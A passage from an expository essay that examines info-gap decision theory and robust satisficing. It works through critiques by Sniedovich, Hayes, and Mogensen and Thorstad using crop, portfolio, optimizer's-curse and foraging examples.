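Sniedovich compares the method to a treasure hunt in Australia in which the searcher guesses Brisbane and looks only nearby, although the treasure could be in Melbourne or the Simpson Desert. He accepts that data and experience can sometimes justify an estimate, but argues that the uncertainty then isn't severe, so info-gap theory can't be a method for severe uncertainty if it relies on a good estimate.

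### Values that never affect the answer

Sniedovich states part of this objection as a theorem. Let h* be the robustness of the most robust option, and suppose the full range of possibilities contains the set U(h* + ε) for some ε > 0, however small. Then h* stays the same no matter how far the range extends beyond that set.

The proof requires only that the sets be nested. At any horizon slightly above h*, every option fails for some value in the set. Larger sets also contain that value, so adding more distant possibilities can't make any option more robust. They also can't make the best option less robust, because they lie outside every set throughout which that option meets the requirement.

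Crop A, for example, has a robustness of 2 if the grower needs 4 tonnes per hectare. If she thought the lowest possible yield was 3 tonnes and then learns that the crop could fail completely, its robustness is still 2. Sniedovich calls this kind of result absurd and concludes that the theory ignores the severity of the uncertainty.

But the same property lets the grower calculate robustness without knowing the worst case. The calculation doesn't use the outer limit, so its result doesn't change when the limit moves. How much this matters depends on what happens farther from the estimate. Crop A misses the requirement at every yield below 4 tonnes and meets it at every yield above, so the grower already knows whether it would succeed at the untested yields. With varieties C and D, the grower knows that D can withstand a very wet season and C can't, but the robustness calculation doesn't use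 this because D first fails on the dry side.

### One portfolio, two estimates

Sniedovich's main numerical example is a simplified version of a portfolio problem from Ben-Haim's 2006 book. An investor divides one unit of money between two assets and needs a total payoff of at least 10. The info-gap sets are circles around the estimated payoffs (ũ₁, ũ₂). If x is the share in asset 1, the robustness is

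ĥ = (xũ₁ + (1 − x)ũ₂ − 10) / √(x² + (1 − x)²)

and the most robust share is

x = (ũ₁ − 10) / (ũ₁ + ũ₂ − 20)

provided both estimates are above 10. With estimates of (16, 14), the best share is 6/10, or 3/5. The predicted payoff is 15.2, so the robustness is 5.2/0.721, or 7.21. With estimates of (20, 20), the best share is 1/2 and the robustness is 14.14.

Sniedovich asks why an investor who can't trust either estimate should prefer the first split to the second, which has almost twice the robustness. But those two figures come from different starting points. Calculating both splits from both estimates gives a fairer comparison:

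| Share in asset 1 | Robustness from (16, 14) | Robustness from (20, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 3/5 | 7.21 | 13.87 |
| 1/2 | 7.07 | 14.14 |

Whichever estimate the investor uses, choosing the other split loses only about 2% of the robustness. Robustness rises from 7.21 to 14.14 almost entirely because the second estimate is more optimistic. Every split breaks even along a straight line through the point (10, 10), and its robustness is the distance from the estimate to that line, so the greatest robustness available is the distance from the estimate to (10, 10). An investor who raises both estimates without good reason gets a higher robustness, even though the assets are no safer.

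Other changes in the estimate have a larger effect on the decision. As Sniedovich moves the estimate from (10, 20) to (20, 10), keeping the sum at 30, the best share in asset 1 rises steadily from 0 to 1. At (19, 11) the best share is 9/10, with a robustness of 9.06. If the assets then pay 8 and 16, this split returns 8.8 and misses the requirement, while an even split would have returned 12. This is consistent with the calculation, which guarantees the requirement only for payoffs within 9.06 of the estimate, and these are about 12.1 away.

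Sniedovich also points out that the tested circle is tiny compared with the full range of payoffs, which is the whole plane. This part of the argument is weak, because a circle with a radius of a million would also be tiny compared with an infinite plane. The investor needs to know whether the true payoffs could realistically lie outside the circle, and she can't learn that from the circle's share of the plane.

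### Are values near the estimate more plausible?

In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed how ecologists use the theory and listed four concerns: the results are sensitive to the initial estimate, the analysis is local, the choice of error model is arbitrary, and analysts bring in judgements of plausibility as they go along. The last concern raises a dilemma about why anyone should start from the estimate.

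If the grower says that rainfall near 500 millimetres is more plausible than rainfall far from it, that is a judgement about likelihood, which info-gap theory is supposed to do without. Hayes and colleagues argue that such appeals to plausibility are incompatible with the theory's core premise, in a passage that Sniedovich reproduces in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008, later updated). In a 2011 report, quoted in Sniedovich's commentary *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*, Hayes had made the point more gently, writing that analysts who chose the theory to avoid specifying probabilities "may be disappointed" to find that they still have to judge which values are plausible.

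If the grower won't make that judgement, she has little reason to rank the varieties by how large a forecast error they can withstand. Sniedovich stresses that, without likelihoods, a value's closeness to the estimate is no evidence that it is the true one. Variety C is guaranteed to succeed within 100 millimetres of the forecast, but D's guarantee covers a range nearly three times as wide. C's guarantee is better only if errors of less than 100 millimetres deserve special attention.

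Even the assumption that smaller errors are more likely doesn't settle the choice. Suppose rainfall follows a normal distribution centred exactly on the forecast:

| Standard deviation (mm) | Chance that C succeeds | Chance that D succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 84% |
| 200 | 38% | 59% |

In both cases rainfall is more likely to be near 500 millimetres than far from it, and C is more robust than D. But C is the better choice only when the standard deviation is below about 97 millimetres. Following the robustness ranking would therefore lead the grower to the better choice when the forecast is fairly accurate, but to the worse one when it isn't, which is when she is supposed to need info-gap theory most.

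She could escape the dilemma with a fairly modest judgement about likelihood. If she knows that the forecast seldom misses by more than 100 millimetres, she has a good reason to plant C, even if she can't give a probability for any particular amount of rain. Sniedovich's choice between a good estimate and severe uncertainty leaves out this intermediate case.

Some users of the theory have accepted the first side of the dilemma. According to Sniedovich, two studies of flood risk, by Hall and Harvey in 2009 and by Hine and Hall in 2010, assumed that info-gap models already treat distant values as less likely. He is right that the axioms contain no such assumption. But he sometimes makes a likelihood judgement of his own, as in his reply to the ecologist Mark Burgman, where he writes that under severe uncertainty the true value is very unlikely to be near the estimate. If nobody has grounds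 for thinking that nearby values are more likely, this claim has no grounds either.

The dilemma doesn't affect every decision. In the earlier choice between oil filters, the aluminium design was safe for every number of filters for which the steel one was, so the designers could prefer aluminium without deciding which numbers were plausible.

### The scale and shape of errors

As crops A and B showed earlier, the ranking can depend on the error scales even if everyone agrees on the estimates. At a requirement of 5 tonnes, changing A's scale from 3 tonnes to 1 reverses the choice, and so does measuring each error as a fraction of its forecast:

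| How the agronomist measures errors | Robustness of crop A | Robustness of crop B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 3 tonnes for A and 1 for B | 1.67 | 3 | B |
| Steps of 1 tonne for both | 5 | 3 | A |
| As a fraction of each forecast | 0.5 | 0.375 | A |

Crop A is forecast to yield 10 tonnes and crop B 8, so A is more robust at every requirement below 10 tonnes, with either equal steps or fractional errors. With yields this simple, an agronomist who has no opinion about which forecast is less reliable will therefore choose the same crop as someone who trusts the forecasts completely.

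The agronomist doesn't need to know the exact scales, because only their ratio affects the ranking. For a requirement r below 8 tonnes, crop B is more robust if A's scale is more than (10 − r)/(8 − r) times B's. For a requirement of 5 tonnes, this threshold is 1.67. She can report the threshold and ask people who know the crops whether A's forecast is at least that much less reliable than B's.

With several unknowns, the analyst also has to decide how to combine their errors into one distance. Sniedovich's portfolio shows how much this can matter. Keep the estimates at (16, 14) and the requirement at 10, and let the horizon limit the larger of the two errors, the square root of the sum of their squares, or their total size. The first choice gives square sets, the second gives Sniedovich's circles, and the third gives diamonds. All three satisfy the info-gap axioms, and each gives a different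 answer:

| Share in asset 1 | Robustness with squares | Robustness with circles | Robustness with diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 7.07 | 10 |
| 3/5 | 5.2 | 7.21 | 8.67 |
| All | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An investor who uses squares puts everything in asset 1, while one who uses diamonds divides the money evenly. With squares, as with the divided field earlier, both worst cases can happen together, so spreading the money gives no protection. With diamonds, a large error in one payoff leaves less room for error in the other, so spreading the money helps a great deal. Choosing a shape therefore means assuming something about whether bad errors tend to occur together. An investor with no view on this has no good reason to prefer one column to another.

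Adjusting scales and shapes doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. Hayes and colleagues found that ecological studies using info-gap theory dealt almost entirely with uncertain parameters, such as the chance that a trap detects a pest. The studies typically left out doubts about the model's structure and about how the parameters depend on each other, which can be just as severe. This is mostly a limitation of how the theory has been used, since an info-gap model can also be a family of functions. But widening the range of a few parameters may still leave out the most serious error.

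### Does it help that the estimate is the best one available?

Defenders of info-gap theory can reply that an analyst has to start somewhere, and that the estimate is the best information available. *Voodoo Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, a page on one of Sniedovich's websites, dismisses this as an excuse for basing results on estimates that are likely to be substantially wrong. The defence explains why the grower starts at 500 millimetres instead of 700, but people sometimes know more than their best estimate. If local records include several seasons with more than 800 millimetres of rain, the grower has a reason to value D's tolerance of wet weather, even if 500 is still her best guess.

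Ben-Haim's better argument is that every theory of robustness starts from the analyst's models. In his 2012 reply to Sniedovich, he writes that low robustness justifies confidence only near the models, while high robustness justifies it over a wide range of errors. He therefore denies that the theory is local. He is right that a guarantee can extend a long way from the estimate. For example, if C succeeded at any rainfall from 0 to 1,000 millimetres, it would be robust in any sense Sniedovich could want.

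The analyst still has to judge whether the robustness is large. For the grower, 100 millimetres is large if forecasts usually miss by 30 and small if they usually miss by 200, so she again needs some idea of which errors are likely. Ben-Haim's reply also works better for assessing one option than for comparing several. Knowing that C can tolerate an error of 100 millimetres is useful, but it doesn't show that C is a better choice than D.

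Burgman defended a more limited use of the theory in 2008. He argued that a conservation agency eventually has to buy a particular reserve or build a particular fence, and then wants to know how far its estimates could be wrong before that decision fails. He added that no method can guarantee that the truth lies inside the safe region. Sniedovich answered that ecologists had used the theory to choose between actions under severe uncertainty, not just to check a choice they had already made. He quoted a 2005 paper that Burgman co-authored, which recommended the theory for finding the action with the greatest immunity to uncertainty. Burgman's defence is a good reason to calculate robustness as a check on a decision, but a weaker reason to rank options by their robustness.

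The dispute continued in *Ecological Applications* after it published a version of Sniedovich's *Fooled by local robustness* (2012) for ecologists. Burgman and Helen Regan replied with the letter *Information-gap decision theory fills a gap in ecological applications*. In *Response to Burgman and Regan* (2014), Sniedovich quotes the letter's phrase "haggling over terminology" and rejects it as an attempt to brush off his criticism. The phrase may fit the argument over whether robustness is a new idea or a stability radius under another name, but the objection about the estimate concerns the decision itself, since a grower who starts from 550 millimetres instead of 500 plants a different variety.

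### Starting from several estimates

An analyst can also repeat the calculation from other starting estimates, since there is often more than one credible candidate. In *Review 13*, Sniedovich discusses a 2009 paper on invasive species and quotes its account of two earlier studies that used different methods to calculate the chance that a species is still present after several surveys fail to find it. If the same option is the most robust from every reasonable estimate, the analyst does not have to decide which estimate is best.

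In his 2011 report, Hayes warned that the theory may be unable to identify a single best action when different starting estimates lead to different answers, as might happen if two equally credible experts give different estimates. He still saw some value in this result, because a ranking of actions that changes where robustness is low shows that current knowledge is too poor for a reliable decision. Analysts will only discover this if they test other estimates, which the theory doesn't require.

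Sniedovich objects that repeating the analysis produces several "best" options and no way to choose between them, because the theory doesn't allow the analyst to call one estimate more likely than another. There is a way to choose without likelihoods, which is to calculate each option's robustness from every estimate and keep the lowest figure. Suppose one expert expects the investor's two assets to pay (19, 11) and another expects (11, 19):

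| Share in asset 1 | Robustness from (19, 11) | Robustness from (11, 19) | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 9.06 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 1/2 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| 1/10 | 1.99 | 9.06 | 1.99 |

Neither expert's estimate alone leads to an even split, but an even split is by far the safest choice for an investor who can't tell which expert is right. But the result depends on which experts she consults. If a third expert expects both assets to pay 9, every split has a lowest robustness of zero and the method can't distinguish between the splits. To exclude the third expert, she has to decide that the estimate isn't credible, which is another judgement of plausibility.

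### Testing many futures

Sniedovich argues that a proper test of robustness has to examine the whole range of possibilities, or at least a sample large enough to represent it. Robust Decision Making, developed mainly at the RAND Corporation by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and others, uses a sample. Its users look for options that perform acceptably across many different futures, rather than measuring distance from a central estimate.

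The analysts begin with candidate options and a computer model of the system. They run each option through the model under many combinations of assumptions and store the results. Next they define success, for instance as meeting a minimum yield or keeping regret low (regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same future). They then use a statistical algorithm to find a simple description of the futures in which an option fails, a step called scenario discovery. The analysts and decision makers use that description to try to improve the option or design a new one, and run the model again.

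For the grower, an analyst might spread the runs evenly from 0 to 1,000 millimetres of rain. Variety C would succeed in 20% of them and D in 55%, so D looks better. The analyst would also see that D fails mainly when rainfall is below 450 millimetres. If the grower built a pond that could supply the equivalent of another 100 millimetres in a dry season, D would succeed with as little as 350 millimetres of rain, or in 65% of the runs.

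These percentages depend on which futures the analyst samples. If the analyst had considered only rainfall between 300 and 550 millimetres, C would have succeeded in 60% of the runs and D without the pond in 40%, which reverses their ranking. Counting successful runs gives every sampled future equal weight, much as Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all possibilities as equally likely. Sniedovich notes that this principle can't apply to a quantity that could be any real number, because no probability distribution spreads evenly over an infinite range. An analyst who samples futures evenly therefore has to limit the range, which info-gap analysis doesn't require.

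Setting those limits again raises the question of which values are plausible. Sniedovich himself quotes a warning by the optimization researchers Rustem and Howe that worst-case strategies become too pessimistic when the range of scenarios is too wide. They advise choosing scenarios "among genuinely likely values", which requires the kind of judgement that info-gap theory tries to avoid. Sampling also becomes harder as the number of unknowns grows. Ten unknowns with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations, and the analyst has to decide which to run and whether some unknowns should vary together.

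Robust Decision Making depends less on the sample when people use it to find weaknesses instead of counting successes. Either set of runs shows that D fails below 450 millimetres, although a sample starting at 460 would miss this. The grower can then ask how often such dry seasons occur, or test whether different probability distributions on the stored results change her choice. She may also find an option that makes the disagreement unimportant. D with the pond succeeds in 80% of the runs between 300 and 550 millimetres, so it beats C in both samples. Its robustness from the original forecast is 150 millimetres, against 100 for C, so a robust satisficer would choose it too.

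## Is there good reason to satisfice robustly instead of maximizing expected value?

The usual norm for choosing under uncertainty is to maximize expected value. The decision maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) argue that this aim may be "self-deceptive" when nobody can give meaningful probabilities. They propose robust satisficing as the standard of rational choice in such cases.

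Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a seventeen-year-old choosing between half a dozen colleges. A decision analyst would have her score each college on everything she cares about, weight the scores by importance and add them up. But the scores are guesses, her interests may change, and she can't know how it will feel to live with her choice. Schwartz and colleagues question whether probabilities attached to these doubts would mean anything. They would instead have her ask which college would still be satisfactory if her estimates turned out to be badly wrong.

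Simon treated satisficing as a concession to human limits, but Schwartz and colleagues argue that even an ideal reasoner should satisfice robustly when the evidence doesn't support probabilities, because no amount of thinking can supply them. Where more effort would supply the missing knowledge, they regard robust satisficing as only a practical shortcut.

They also compare asking which retirement investment strategy has the highest expected value with asking which would produce $1 million under the widest range of conditions. The answers may well differ. But Sniedovich, in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, objects that the argument takes the target as given, even though a higher target leaves less robustness.

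Showing that probabilities are unreliable also doesn't show that people do better without them. But maximizers do go wrong in a predictable way in one respect, which strengthens the case against maximizing.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose two crops both have a true average yield of 8 tonnes per hectare. An agronomist's forecast for each is equally likely to be 2 tonnes too high or 2 tonnes too low, so each forecast is right on average. The grower plants whichever crop has the higher forecast. Four cases are equally likely:

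| Forecast for first crop | Forecast for second crop | Forecast for the crop she plants | True average yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The forecast for the crop she plants averages 9 tonnes, so on average she gets a tonne less than she expects. This happens because the higher forecast, which she picks, tends to be the one with the larger upward error.

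James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces some of their results. When the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. The disappointment is smaller when the options share errors. If the agronomist's two forecasts were always wrong in the same direction, the grower would see 6 half the time and 10 the other half, so on average she would get what she expected.

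The proof is short. Let V* be the estimate for the chosen option and v* its true value, and let V′ and v′ be the estimate and true value for the option that is really best. V* is at least V′, because the decision maker picks the highest estimate. v* is at most v′, because no option is truly better than the best one. Therefore

V* − v* ≥ V′ − v′

If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the average disappointment on the left can't be negative.

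The optimizer's curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart. Ben-Haim's notes reproduce Smith and Winkler's original figures for this case, which came from a faulty simulation, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) confirms the pattern. For two options whose true values differ by d, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the average disappointment is e^(−d²/4)/√π. That is 0.56 when the options are equally good and 0.21 when they differ by two standard deviations.

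Disappointment doesn't prove that the decision was bad. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer overestimates the value of the choice but doesn't necessarily choose badly. In the table, the grower could not have done better by planting the other crop.

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate can choose badly when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box reads 50 and is off by at most 1. The labels on the other nine may be off by as much as 20, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so someone who trusts the labels picks the box marked 60 and misses the first box, which holds at least 49.

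### Shrinking the estimates or setting a requirement

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the decision maker writes down a prior distribution for the true values, and she then combines each estimate with it. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate has normal errors with standard deviation σ, then

adjusted estimate = m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

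The noisier an estimate is, the further this formula pulls it towards the prior mean. The forecasts for crops A and B were 10 and 8 tonnes, with error scales of 3 and 1. Suppose these scales are the standard deviations of the forecast errors, and the prior has a standard deviation of 2 tonnes:

| Prior mean | Adjusted forecast for A | Adjusted forecast for B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.23 | 7.60 | B |
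| 9 | 9.31 | 8.20 | A |

The remedy eliminates the average disappointment if the prior and the error model are right, but some remains if the prior is too optimistic. Ben-Haim objects by asking, "where do you get these pdf's?" (probability density functions, which describe distributions). In this example, the grower should plant B if comparable crops average less than 6.75 tonnes and A if they average more. She could look up that average for familiar crops, but for a new kind of crop she may not know which crops are comparable.

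Ben-Haim responds by setting a requirement and ranking the options by robustness. He describes the gap between the forecast and the requirement as a regret, because the outcome could fall that far below the forecast and still be acceptable.

This method also leads to a better choice of box. For someone who needs 45 coins, the reliable box has a robustness of 5, compared with 0.75 for the box marked 60. She would switch to the box marked 60 only if she needed more than about 49.5 coins. Both remedies penalize noisy estimates, but robust satisficing requires her to specify how many coins she needs instead of a prior.

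However, robust satisficing doesn't remove the curse. Suppose ten crops all have a true average of 8 tonnes, the forecasts have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 tonne, the error scale is also 1, and the grower needs 6 tonnes. Calculated from the true average, each crop's robustness would be 2. But the grower calculates robustness from the forecasts and picks the crop with the highest, which averages about 3.5. The guarantee still holds for distance from the forecast, but her safety margin looks much larger than it is. She could reduce this error by shrinking the forecasts before calculating robustness. Schwartz and colleagues allow for this combination, since they recommend building the best model one can, with measures of risk if desired, and then asking how wrong it could be.

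### Does robustness rely on hidden probabilities?

The fullest philosophical examination of the norm is Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022). The paper discusses robust satisficing as it is used in Robust Decision Making, where analysts test policies across many simulated futures, and sets info-gap theory aside.

Mogensen and Thorstad begin their case for robustness by replying to the philosopher John Broome, who advises climate policymakers to settle on the best probabilities they can and maximize expected value. They argue that a policy that is best under those probabilities may be disastrous under other probability distributions that the evidence also allows.

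Mogensen and Thorstad extend the worry to rules that already use a set of distributions. One rule permits any policy that is best on at least one distribution in the set, even if other policies are better on nearly all the rest. Γ-maximin ranks policies only by their lowest expected value. The Hurwicz rule uses a weighted average of each policy's lowest and highest expected values, ignoring everything in between. Suppose two tax policies have the same lowest and highest expected values, but one does much better under moderate conditions. Mogensen and Thorstad think a concern for robustness should favour that policy, but neither Γ-maximin nor the Hurwicz rule distinguishes between the two.

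They therefore consider a norm that favours the policy with satisfactory expected results on the largest share of the distributions. But comparing shares requires a way to measure parts of the set, and such a measure looks like a probability distribution over probability distributions. The statistician Leonard Savage saw that this leads back to a single probability, which severe uncertainty was supposed to rule out. For example, if an official gives equal weight to the hypotheses that the chance of a flood is 0.2 and that it is 0.6, her own probability of a flood is 0.4.

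Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one distribution in the set is correct. Philosophers such as James Joyce hold that vague evidence calls for an equally vague opinion, which the whole set represents, so no single member is correct. But Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that everyone will accept this, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", as if a correct distribution existed. The reply fails when analysts count futures instead of distributions, as they more commonly do in Robust Decision Making, because exactly one future will happen.

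Info-gap theory avoids the counting problem because robustness is the distance to the nearest failure and doesn't depend on how many values lie within that distance. Schwartz and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection that robust satisficing relies on hidden probabilities. Suppose Brown University has three professors of field biology and Swarthmore College has one. More professors could leave Brown than Swarthmore before a student's choice became unsatisfactory, and she can work this out without any probabilities.

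But the count is a reason to choose Brown only if professors are about as likely to leave one college as the other. If all three at Brown depend on a grant that is about to end, losing all three may be more likely than losing one at Swarthmore. The calculation contains no probabilities, but the student needs to judge how likely the departures are before she can act on it, as the grower did when she compared error scales.

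Mogensen and Thorstad's positive argument is also awkward for info-gap theory. They object to rules that base the choice on extreme cases, and an option's robustness is determined by its nearest failure. In the earlier rainfall example, variety C was more robust than D, although D succeeded over a much wider range. Someone who wants good performance across most possibilities would probably plant D.

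### Why settle for good enough?

A decision-maker can value robustness without satisficing. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed the domain criterion, which favours the option that is best, not just good enough, under the largest share of probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad call this robust optimizing and use voting theory to ask whether satisficing improves on it.

Mogensen and Thorstad treat each distribution as a voter. Starr's rule then works like plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, and robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each voter may back every acceptable candidate. Suppose a carbon tax combined with subsidies is best under 60% of the distributions and the tax alone is best under 40%. The combined policy wins under Starr's rule. But if analysts split it into two versions with different subsidies, each best under 30% of the distributions,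 the tax alone wins. Under approval voting, the split matters little because a distribution that makes one version acceptable will usually make the other acceptable too. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a strong reason to prefer satisficing, because how finely analysts divide up the options is largely arbitrary.

The protection depends on what counts as good enough. Users of Robust Decision Making often accept an option if its regret is small, meaning it does nearly as well as the best option available in the same future. Suppose wheat passes this test in four of seven possible seasons and barley passes in the other three. A seed company then offers a new crop that far outperforms wheat in two of wheat's four seasons and fails in the other five seasons. Wheat and the new crop now pass in only two seasons each, so barley wins with three, although neither wheat nor barley has changed.

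Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. They add that an outcome can be a catastrophe even if people couldn't have had a much better one. For example, a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could prevent it. Lempert and his colleagues favour regret because decision makers don't want to look foolish in retrospect, but Mogensen and Thorstad give this reason less weight.

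When the performance threshold is fixed, an analyst calculates each option's info-gap robustness without considering the other options, so adding an option can't change how the existing ones rank.

The info-gap version of robust optimizing is also a poor alternative. Suppose the grower measured how far the forecasts could be wrong before a crop stopped being the best. The info-gap sets start from the forecasts, so a crop that isn't best according to them fails immediately. Apart from ties, she would always plant the crop with the highest forecast. An info-gap analyst who wants robustness to change the decision therefore has to require something less than the best.

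The voting argument favours robust satisficing over Starr's rule, but Mogensen and Thorstad accept that other voting methods, which need no threshold, might be better still. The argument also gives no reason to stop maximizing expected value when someone has a well-supported prior.

### Can a Bayesian always find a matching prior?

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. An option that nothing dominates is admissible, and the same terms apply to rules for choosing options. Complete class theorems, which Wald pioneered, state conditions under which every admissible rule maximizes expected value for some prior. A simple version assumes finitely many states and lets the decision maker choose at random between options. With infinitely many states, a sequence of priors may be needed instead of a single one. According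 to *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive?*, the result got statisticians interested in Bayesian methods in the 1950s.

A Bayesian can use these theorems to object to robust satisficing. If a robust satisficer's choice is admissible, she could have reached it by maximizing expected value. If it isn't, another option would have done at least as well in every state and better in some.

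Suppose the next season will be either dry or wet. Crop X yields 4 tonnes in a dry season and 10 in a wet one, while crop Y yields 7 in both. A grower who needs at least 6 tonnes in either case plants Y. A grower who maximizes expected yield also plants Y if they think a wet season is less likely than a dry one.

Now suppose Y yields only 6.5 tonnes, and crop Z yields 10 tonnes in a dry season and 4 in a wet one. Planting half the field with X and half with Z gives 7 tonnes in either season, so the divided field dominates Y, and no prior makes Y the best choice. But Y and the divided field both meet the requirement in every season, so robust satisficing alone gives the grower no reason to reject Y. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest fixing this by treating robust satisficing as necessary for a rational choice but not sufficient. The grower can then rule out dominated options before choosing among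 the rest.

The main reply to the Bayesian is that the theorems don't identify which prior to use. In the first example, many priors lead to Y and many lead to X. The grower can't learn from the theorem whether a wet season is less likely than a dry one. The grower chooses first and an observer then finds a prior that fits the choice, so the choice isn't derived from the prior as it would be for a Bayesian.

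A matching prior can still be a useful check. In the herd example, the prior that matched the inspectors' most robust choice had a mean infection probability of 0.0016. If the inspectors have good evidence that infection is far rarer than that, they should ask whether the expected cost they set out to guarantee was sensible.

A defender could also accept expected value as the ideal and recommend robust satisficing as a practical method. In a later essay, Thorstad takes a similar view of Robust Decision Making. He argues that it is a heuristic for institutions, not a new account of what makes a decision right. On his account, it deliberately leaves out some information and guides people in finding options and revising their models. This claim is more modest than the one Schwartz and colleagues make for robust satisficing, and it needs evidence that people who use the method decide well. Mogensen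 and Thorstad point out that such evidence is scarce for long-term policies, because nobody has yet seen their results.

### Near misses and large surpluses

Robust satisficing treats all outcomes that meet a given requirement alike, and all that fall short of it alike. When a proxy theorem applies, the most robust option is also the most likely to succeed, so choosing it is equivalent to maximizing expected value with every success worth 1 and every failure worth 0. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted a similar equivalence in 1972 for their own measure of robustness, which counts how many acceptable long-run outcomes a first decision leaves open.

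Scoring outcomes this way can lead to strange choices. Suppose a grower needs 6 tonnes, and the yields of crops E and F are normally distributed around their forecasts:

| Crop | Forecast | Error scale | Robustness | Chance of success | Average shortfall when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 6.21 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 98.2% | 0.04 tonnes |
| F | 16 | 5 | 2.0 | 97.7% | 1.9 tonnes |

A robust satisficer plants E. She gives up almost 10 tonnes in an average season to reduce her shortfalls from one season in 44 to one in 56. If F's forecast rises to 16.6 tonnes, its robustness becomes 2.12 and she switches to F, although F's shortfalls are about 50 times as large as E's. Neither the surplus nor the size of the shortfalls affects her decision.

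This is reasonable if she will lose the farm after any shortfall, however small, and has no use for extra grain. Most requirements aren't like that. Someone who hoped to retire with $1 million and has $990,000 is much better off than someone with $100,000, but both have missed the target.

Adding a second, lower requirement of at least 3 tonnes doesn't help. Each crop is more robust for 3 tonnes than for 6, so the smaller of its two robustness values is still the one for 6 tonnes. Opportuneness would favour F, but the grower would still have to decide how much robustness to give up for opportuneness.

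A more promising repair is to change what the requirement applies to. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that people who already include risk in a utility function can set a requirement for that function and maximize robustness to errors in the models behind it. For example, the grower could require a minimum expected utility and treat the probability distribution of yields as the unknown. Large surpluses and near misses would then count toward the expected utility. But she would need a utility function and a best-guess distribution, the same things she would need to maximize expected value.

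## Do robust satisficers survive better than maximizers?

Treating every outcome as either a success or a failure suited few of the growers in earlier examples, but it may suit a hungry animal. An animal that finds too little food dies, while one that finds more than enough may gain little from the surplus. Ben-Haim uses this in an evolutionary argument with three premises:

1. An animal needs a minimum amount of energy to survive.
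2. A more robust way of foraging is more likely to provide that minimum.
3. Natural selection favours animals that are more likely to survive.

If all three are true, selection should favour animals that forage like robust satisficers, whether or not they calculate anything.

The argument is against maximizing energy, which means feeding wherever the best estimates predict the most food, not against maximizing the chance of survival. In the blog post *(Even) God is a Satisficer* (2011), Ben-Haim writes that the animal does maximize its confidence of getting enough energy. By definition, a robust satisficer can at best equal the survival chances of an animal that maximizes its probability of survival.

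### A forager with an hour left

Ben-Haim illustrates the argument with an animal that must collect enough energy before nightfall. Suppose it has an hour left. Its present site reliably yields 1 unit of energy per hour. Another site has an estimated yield of 1.1, with an error scale of 0.1. If the animal stays for a fraction t of the hour and then moves, its robustness for a need of r units is

ĥ = (t + 1.1(1 − t) − r) / (0.1(1 − t))

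An animal that stays for 0.1 of the hour expects 1.09 units, and one that stays for 0.4 expects 1.06.

| Energy needed | Robustness of staying for 0.1 of the hour | Robustness of staying for 0.4 of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.22 | 4.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

The curves cross at 1, the amount the animal would get by never leaving the reliable site. If it needs less than that, time at the reliable site protects it against a bad result at the other site. If it needs more, the reliable site can't provide enough, and the animal has to make up for time spent there by getting more at the other site.

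Survival depends on the same unknown, the other site's yield, whether the animal stays longer or leaves early, so one of the proxy theorems applies. If the animal needs 0.8 to survive, the other site must yield at least 0.67 if it stays longer and at least 0.78 if it leaves early. Staying longer is therefore at least as safe under any probability distribution for that yield.

If the animal can choose any length of stay, an intermediate stay is never the most robust. An animal that needs 1 unit or less can stay for the whole hour and be certain of surviving. One that needs more should leave at once. At a need of 1.05, for example, leaving at once has a robustness of 0.5.

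Small differences in safety can matter over a lifetime. Suppose the other site's yield is normally distributed and independent from day to day, with the estimate as its mean and the error scale as its standard deviation. With a need of 0.8, the early leaver has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of starving each night. Over 200 nights, about 12% of early leavers would die, compared with about 0.15% of those that stay longer, which give up only 3% of their expected energy.

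If the need falls to 0.5, however, both risks of starvation are below one in ten billion per night. A robust satisficer still prefers the longer stay, because the longer stay has a robustness of 9.33, compared with 6.56 for the shorter one. But the satisficer gives up 3% of its food for almost no extra safety. If surplus food helps animals raise more young, selection would favour those that leave early. One commenter on Ben-Haim's post made the same point, noting that standard foraging theory assumes more food means more offspring.

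### Why do animals stay so long?

Ecologists often compare the behavior of foraging animals with the predictions of the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976. According to the theorem, an animal maximizes its long-run rate of energy intake by leaving a feeding patch when its intake rate there drops to the average for the whole habitat. In experiments, animals tend to stay longer than this.

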